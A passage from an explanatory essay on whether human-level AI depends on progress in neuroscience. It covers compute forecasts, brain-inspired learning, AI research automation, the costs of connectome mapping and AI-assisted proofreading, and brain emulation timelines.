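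By 2026, the median date did look too late, mainly because the forecast underestimated progress in algorithms rather than because of its biological figures. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with the actual growth of "effective computation", which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year instead of the assumed 1.3 times. At the actual growth rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of 22.

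The largest language model of 2020 took about 10²³ calculations to train. If effective computation has grown at the faster rate since then, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ calculations in 2020. That is above Cotra's lifetime estimate and about a hundredth of her estimate for a brain-sized network with quick feedback. The radically new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten, but he was right to expect AI sooner.

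### Learning rules and learned contents

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI to use learning methods like the brain's. But he thinks researchers can find those methods without explaining everything a brain has learned or every detail of how its cells work.

*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* grants that some of the brain's mechanisms may be impossible to explain in practice. Its example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in 1996. The circuit had only 37 logic gates and did something that seemed impossible with those parts. It apparently exploited stray electrical effects, and behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons offer evolution many more such side effects to exploit.

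Byrnes thinks the useful part of what a circuit does must be much simpler than its full mechanism. Biologists have studied the crustacean stomach circuit for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, but its job is to produce a rhythm, and a programmer can do that in one line of code. An engineer who needs a rhythm can ignore both the mechanism and the differences between individual crabs. Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a full account of a 100-neuron worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, whereas any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to a rare event.

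Much of Byrnes's case depends on how the brain divides its work. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies innate reactions and drives such as hunger. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls these the learning and steering subsystems. A short program can train an artificial network with millions of weights that nobody can fully interpret. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes likens the knowledge needed to build brain-like AI to knowing how to train such a network.

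In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Byrnes said that people who put human-level AI 100 to 300 years away were often estimating instead how long it will take to understand the brain completely. This would explain why neuroscientists can be right about their own field and wrong about AI. But his optimism depends on the cortex using a small number of learning rules. If different areas use many different rules, or evolution has wired more knowledge into the cortex than he thinks, researchers will have more to discover.

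### How engineers train a large language model

A large language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. Software splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives a probability for each possible next token. A loss function scores the prediction, commonly as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2 bits if *p* was a quarter and 1 bit if it was a half. A method called backpropagation then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The software adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward responses that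 people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly. No step uses a connectome, a recording of neurons or a theory of the cortex. Engineers choose the network's layout mostly by testing which version performs best. Human brains contribute indirectly, because people write the text and rate the answers.

### What AI took from neuroscience

The artificial neuron does descend from neuroscience, through the on-off neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. The 1943 model left out most of what biologists already knew about neurons, and the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

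Convolutional networks, which led to much of the progress in computer vision after 2012, draw on a more specific finding from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one particular place, and others that respond to the same edge across a range of places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of neuron. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

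A convolutional network uses the same small detector all over an image, which greatly reduces how much it has to learn. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, connecting every pixel to each of 784 units takes 614,656 weights, while a single detector covering 5 by 5 pixels takes 25. The brain cannot share weights like this because each neuron has its own synapses. Engineers therefore changed the idea when they borrowed it from the brain.

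Researchers later found that more training data could replace much of the structure that convolutional networks had borrowed from the visual cortex. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a vision network that lacked most of this built-in structure. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

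Ideas about reinforcement learning have moved in both directions. Psychologists had studied how animals learn from reward for decades before Sutton and Andrew Barto turned similar ideas into algorithms. One of these learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened:

error = *r* + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation),

where *r* is the reward received and *V* is the future reward expected in each situation. (This version leaves out the usual discount for delay.) Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1. If the juice is a surprise, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If a light has already led the animal to expect it, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the expected juice does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

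Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice, stopped responding to the juice once a light predicted it, and briefly stopped firing when the expected juice did not arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the algorithm explained these results. Neuroscientists got one of their most successful theories from AI research.

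All three borrowed principles fit into a sentence or an equation. The biological findings behind the artificial neuron and the convolutional network date from the 1960s or earlier, long before anyone had mapped a whole nervous system. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation in 2017. AI's history therefore suggests that neuroscience can provide useful ideas, but it gives little support to the claim that engineers need a full account of the brain.

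### What AI could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, with results at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, more than sixteen times the earlier rate.

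AI has also answered questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

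The next day, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The system therefore could not have found the answer by repeating what experts believed.

Effective computation has grown exponentially, and the systems trained with it have gained abilities quickly without an explanation of the brain. These results refute Allen and Greaves's fifth premise, that AI research was not improving exponentially and was also subject to the complexity brake, as a reason to rule out building AI from scratch. Because this route remains open, their argument by elimination fails. Their premises about neuroscience and copying brains could still be true. Their first premise,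 that faster hardware is not enough, could also be true, since engineers needed new software such as the transformer as well.

Their forecast has not failed yet, since Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on 58.7% of the projects. The score does not show whether those failures come from many small weaknesses that more training would fix or from an important missing ability. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and end when the client has the finished product, whereas many jobs require people to keep learning for years. Proofs suit AI unusually well because software can check them, so correct ones are easier to reward during training. Checking whether a business strategy was right is much harder.

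### Abilities that may need ideas from the brain

A defender of Allen and Greaves can still meet Kokotajlo's challenge by naming an ability that AI needs and engineers do not know how to provide. Energy efficiency is a poor candidate. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $20 an hour, which is less than many people earn.

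Learning from few examples is a better one, and Kokotajlo himself set out the case for it. Nobody can give an AI system millions of practice runs at managing a company or leading an army. A slow learner would make damaging mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it learned them. Larger networks do learn from fewer examples, but perhaps not by enough to match people. Kokotajlo was not convinced, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need a bird's energy efficiency or its control in flight.

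A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2026 that it was not clear AI had made much progress in learning from less data. He thought companies had mostly broadened and improved their training data.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most comparisons of sample efficiency between people and deep learning are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects and people move, while an artificial network often starts from nothing. The essay cites Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects. The time people took to finish rose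 from under 2 minutes to over 20. People had learned the original game quickly largely because they already knew what ladders, keys and monsters were for.

Byrnes replied with a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by thirty hours of driving. He said no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, or companies would have used it instead of spending years developing self-driving cars. He also noted that people born deaf and blind can be just as intelligent as others, although they receive a tiny fraction of the usual sensory data.

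The essay's author thought a much larger version of an existing system might learn to drive from about two years of varied experience, but agreed that some algorithmic ideas were still missing. Prior knowledge therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the gap. Nobody has tried Byrnes's comparison at full scale. Even if existing algorithms failed it, the missing ideas would not have to come from neuroscience.

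Lasting learning on the job is another candidate. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. It can use what it reads during a task and consult saved notes later, but it does not build skill through practice as an employee does. If engineers simply keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose some of what it had learned. Neuroscience offers one possible solution. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus learns new events quickly, then replays them so that the cortex can absorb them gradually without overwriting older knowledge.

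Some people expect AI to succeed without solving this problem. One commenter on the June essay predicted that larger language models with more reinforcement learning would reach general intelligence but remain slow to learn deep skills. Other proposals borrow only general ideas from the brain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, because brains seem to have enormous capacity but learn from little data. Asterisk suggests that evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own training goals, which could help an animal learn what it most needs to know. Testing either idea in AI would not require a map of the brain's connections.

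### Does AI research have its own complexity brake?

Each improvement in a language model does take more computation than the last. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. But if effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the loss halves about every six years, which is still exponential improvement. The work gets harder, but not fast enough to cancel the growth in computation.

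That growth may not last. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the slowdown continues, progress will depend more on how quickly researchers can invent better algorithms.

AI can already do some of that research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

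Inventing a new method has proved harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Allen and Greaves thought science depended on unpredictable insights, and this test came closest to requiring one.

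If AI speeds up only part of research, the rest limits the overall gain. If half the work becomes ten times as fast and the other half does not change, the whole takes 55% as long, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Google DeepMind's experience in October 2026 was consistent with such a bottleneck. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

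However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is better evidence because it was based on measurements, including an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer gains that the index did not yet reflect. A rise in the index above its earlier trend would support his claim.

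## Whether AI can speed up neuroscience

Allen and Greaves based the complexity brake on the record of human scientists, who spend years on experiments and occasionally have an insight. If AI can do part of that work, understanding of the brain could grow faster even if each advance is harder than the last. The chip industry sustained its exponential progress in a similar way, by adding researchers. How much AI can help depends on which parts of the work it can do. The best-documented example of such work is mapping a connectome.

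### The steps of making a connectome

| Step | Help from AI so far |
|---|---|
| Preserve the brain with chemicals | Little |
| Slice it, or expand it in a gel | Little |
| Photograph it under a microscope | Limited, since most gains came from better microscopes |
| Trace each neuron through the images | Very large, since software does nearly all of it |
| Proofread the tracing | Large and growing |
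| Explain what the circuits do | Some, mainly in predicting activity and behaviour |

AI has helped most with work that consists of looking at images on a screen. Software that traces neurons in these images makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one. People have had to find and fix both.

The male fly map shows how much of this work remained. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), reports that seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the nervous system. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour for each of the 166,691 neurons. *Autoproof*, by Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate of 50 to 100 person-years for the hemibrain, which was published in 2020. The hemibrain had about 25,000 neurons, so each took four to eight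 hours. Some of the difference comes from the male map's large visual areas, which contain many small neurons, but better software probably explains much of it.

Huang and colleagues, working on the same male fly, trained a network on 40,000 proofreaders' decisions about whether to join two fragments, then tested it on 20,000 others. About a fifth of the test cases were real joins. The network could find 90% of these, and 90% of the joins it proposed were correct. For example, if 200 of 1,000 candidates were real joins, the network would propose 200, of which 180 would be correct. A person who checked only the proposals would find 90% of the real joins with 20% of the effort of checking every candidate.

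The team also ran a version of the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had time to examine. It accepted 200,000 joins without human review, at an expected error rate below 3%, which saved about four person-years. But this added only 1.3 percentage points to the share of connections with both partners identified, which was still just 40.1% in the preprint's map. Identifying the rest at the same rate would take the equivalent of more than 180 person-years. Proofreaders start with the fragments that have the most synapses, so each later fragment adds fewer connections. This is a small complexity brake within proofreading, which software helps to counter.

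### Specialised and general AI

The AI that speeds up proofreading is mostly specialised. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) trained one network on expert decisions drawn from a collection of more than 716,000, covering mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data. The network matched human accuracy at correcting splits and spotting merges.

General models did much worse on the same kind of decision in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers coloured two fragments in a set of microscope images and asked each model whether both belonged to one neuron. Guessing would score 50%. On mouse tissue, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.1% with no examples and 76.4% with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% and 74.1%. A much smaller open model reached 93.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it on a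 few thousand labelled examples for each task. The best specialist networks reached 94.9%.

General training did help with unfamiliar brains. Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on human tissue, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The best one scored 77.3% at spotting merges, compared with 66.9% for the best specialist network. This matters for any species that nobody has proofread before. But 77.3% is far too low to use without human checks. Even at 95% accuracy, only about 36% of neurons would be free of mistakes if each needed 20 independent decisions.

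### What a mouse brain would cost

According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the British research foundation Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, which implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. These figures are rough. With the microscope running costs that Zanichelli and colleagues used, imaging alone would cost $0.7–3.5 billion.

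Google and its collaborators have since developed PATHFINDER, a tracing system that proposes ways to assemble fragments into a neuron, then uses a network trained on real neurons to judge whether each resulting shape is plausible. Januszewski, Templier and colleagues report in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* that it made a tenth as many errors on mouse axons as earlier software and could make proofreading up to 84 times faster. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million.

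Two other figures suggest a smaller saving. Schons gives PATHFINDER's proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a later improvement that reduced errors by 4.4% and would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If effort is proportional to errors, the total before that improvement was about 3,600 person-years. Both totals are about 28 times smaller than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, so the 84-fold figure probably starts from a higher estimate than Wellcome's. At Wellcome's cost per person-year, proofreading would cost $250–750 million.

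The nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio (2024) adapted Wellcome's estimate, adding $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons by computer. This changes the budget as follows.

| Step | Wellcome's estimate, as adapted | With a 28-fold saving in proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning and tracing by computer | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
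| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | $0.25–0.75 billion |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | $1.35–1.85 billion |

Making proofreading 28 times cheaper makes the whole project only 6 to 12 times cheaper, because most of the remaining cost is for microscopes and computers. The schedule is harder to shorten. Wellcome's plan had 20 microscopes running for about five years, and faster proofreading cannot bring the project below that without more microscopes. PATHFINDER's results come from axons in one piece of cortex, and other parts of the brain may be harder to trace.

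Schons thinks mapping a mouse brain could cost about $100 million and take five years, because he also expects savings from expansion microscopy and a method called PRISM. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) describe PRISM in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. They used viruses to make each neuron produce a random selection of 18 marker proteins. The 262,143 possible combinations work like barcodes, which software can use to tell neighbouring neurons apart and to reconnect a neuron across a damaged section. In the pilot study, the barcodes let the software trace labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error. The sample was about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and a fifth of the cells did not have a unique barcode. The chemistry made the AI's task easier, and more intelligence alone would not have produced the same images.

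### Predicting activity and searching for theories

AI's contribution to explanation is harder to measure than its contribution to mapping. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. They tested whether it could predict the responses of new mice, and responses to new kinds of video, such as moving noise patterns. The pretrained network needed much less data from each new mouse to predict its responses well than a network trained from scratch on that mouse. It could also predict some anatomical features of the neurons, including their types.

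A good model of this kind lets researchers test thousands of images on a computer and show only the most informative ones to a live mouse, which can save a lot of laboratory time. But the model is a large network that nobody fully understands, so its predictions do not explain the cortex, just as the simulator in Jonas and Kording's study did not explain the chip.

A second approach is to search for theories that people can read. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write short computer programs, each a possible account of how an animal learns from rewards. The researchers scored each program by how well it predicted recorded choices, then gave the best ones back to the language model to improve. The data came from people, rats and fruit flies choosing between options with uncertain rewards.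 For each species, the discovered programs predicted choices better than the best model scientists had built by hand, often after years of work.

This is directly relevant to Jonas and Kording's worry that the right hypothesis about a brain would be easy to test but hard to find, because a computer can propose and test hypotheses far faster than a person can. However, the task was simple, researchers already had plenty of data on it, and testing a wrong program wasted only a little computing time. Programs that match an animal's choices may also work quite differently from its brain, just as different circuits can produce the same rhythm in crabs, so finding out which program the brain resembles takes new experiments.

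### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that AI will greatly speed up biology. He studied neural circuits for his doctorate. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined AI that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He predicted that once such AI exists, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

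Amodei argued that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He thought there was perhaps one a year, and that many were tools for measuring or controlling living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of very talented people make these discoveries, often several each. Some could have come much earlier, since biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into an editing tool. Amodei concluded that a huge supply of talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

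He expected the same in neuroscience, including better tools for measuring and stimulating neurons and probably cures for most mental illness. He also thought neuroscientists could learn from AI itself. If a simple training goal and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour, then the goal and the network's general design are more interesting than the details of every circuit. Byrnes reached a similar view by thinking about how the cortex learns.

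Expansion microscopy supports Amodei's argument. Its gel resembles the absorbent material in nappies, which had been on sale for decades before researchers first reported the technique in 2015. A more inventive scientist might have thought of it in the 1990s, but this is easy to see now partly because of hindsight. AI models were also weak at inventing methods in 2026, as Epoch AI found when it asked them to match an unfamiliar training method devised by humans.

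The neuroscientists' median forecast for a human brain emulation was 2125. If ordinary progress continued until 2030 and then became ten times as fast, which is Amodei's rate, the remaining 95 years of work would take nine and a half, and the emulation would arrive around 2040. Some respondents may already have allowed for help from AI, in which case this estimate counts that help twice. Amodei himself thought copying a human mind into software was almost certainly possible in principle but likely to take longer than his 5 to 10 years, even with very capable AI.

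### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Many of those steps happen in tissue, where chemicals need time to spread and react, and preparing a large brain sample can take weeks. PRISM needed seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing. Laboratories can prepare many samples in parallel, which produces more data but does not make the first result arrive sooner.

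The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If one cycle takes two months, a project that needs 30 cycles in a row takes five years. A better scientist cannot shorten each cycle but may need only ten, which would take 20 months. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Schons is about how many cycles intelligence can save, and neither has data from the kind of AI Amodei imagined.

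Recording from live animals has a similar limit. A mouse takes about two months to mature, and a study of memories that last six months takes at least six months. Schons expects software to take over nearly all proofreading in the coming years, but no such leap in recordings from mammals. AI could fill the gaps only by inferring activity from structure, which nobody has shown is possible at that scale.

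Data that combine activity and wiring from the same animal are the most useful for learning to make that inference, but they are scarce. In one project, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain reported in September 2026 that their team had released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure in one larval zebrafish.

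The largest such dataset from a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In 1979, Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, cited such a dataset as an example of what neuroscientists could never achieve. "It is no use asking for the impossible," he wrote. More than 100 scientists have since produced it, The New York Times (2025) reported. Crick's mistake is a reason not to treat today's obstacles as permanent, but the number of people involved also shows how much labour this kind of data requires.

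More intelligence cannot recover information that an experiment did not collect. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often fit several models of a circuit equally well. For example, if two neurons always fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. AI can choose which neuron to test, but someone still has to stimulate or silence it in a living animal to find out which explanation is right.

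Ethics also limits experiments on human brains. Researchers place electrodes deep in a person's brain only when the person medically needs them, so researchers cannot freely choose where to record or what to disturb. They have raised kittens in the dark to see how the visual cortex develops, but nobody may do this to a child. AI could help scientists learn more from the patients they have, but it would not make such experiments acceptable.

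Speeding up the earlier stages of research can also leave testing as the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI helps it generate a hundred instead of ten. The laboratory can still test only ten. It gains if AI helps it pick a better ten, but the other ninety join a backlog. This problem is especially likely in neuroscience because so many of its tests need living animals.

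### Which comes first

Allen and Greaves's argument requires neuroscience to advance before human-level AI arrives. If AI can do most of a neuroscientist's work first, then fast neuroscience is a result of that AI and cannot be a precondition for it. The more the case for exponential progress in neuroscience relies on Amodei's argument, the less that progress can affect when human-level AI arrives.

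The forecasts mostly have AI arriving first, though the margin is too small to rely on. Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The AI experts' dates for even odds, 2047 and about 2057, are close to his optimistic date for a human emulation and long before the neuroscientists' median. AI experts have also tended to predict progress later than it happened.

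Even after very capable AI arrived, a human emulation would probably not follow immediately. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. The team would want to practise first on mice and perhaps monkeys. It would also have to learn how synapses change over hours and days, which a single scan cannot show. This work could easily take more than a year, during which AI would continue to improve. The first emulations would be expensive to run. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would require about 20,000 graphics processors.

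Some researchers think brain maps could still influence how AI turns out. Payne and colleagues list "building safer and human-like AI" among the reasons to map mammalian brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that some people expect AI with a brain-like design to be easier to align with human values. On this view, neuroscientists should hurry because AI is coming soon. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, is optimistic about the field's pace in its newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), but acknowledges that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

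Schons began studying emulation in the hope of passing human values on to AI, but he has become less certain of the idea because AI is developing so quickly. A more modest hope is that AI researchers will learn something useful from emulating part of a brain, or a small one, before anyone can emulate a person. Schons thinks roughly $100 million would pay for an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. If the estimate of three to eight years for such an emulation is right, it may come early enough for AI researchers to find out whether it helps them.
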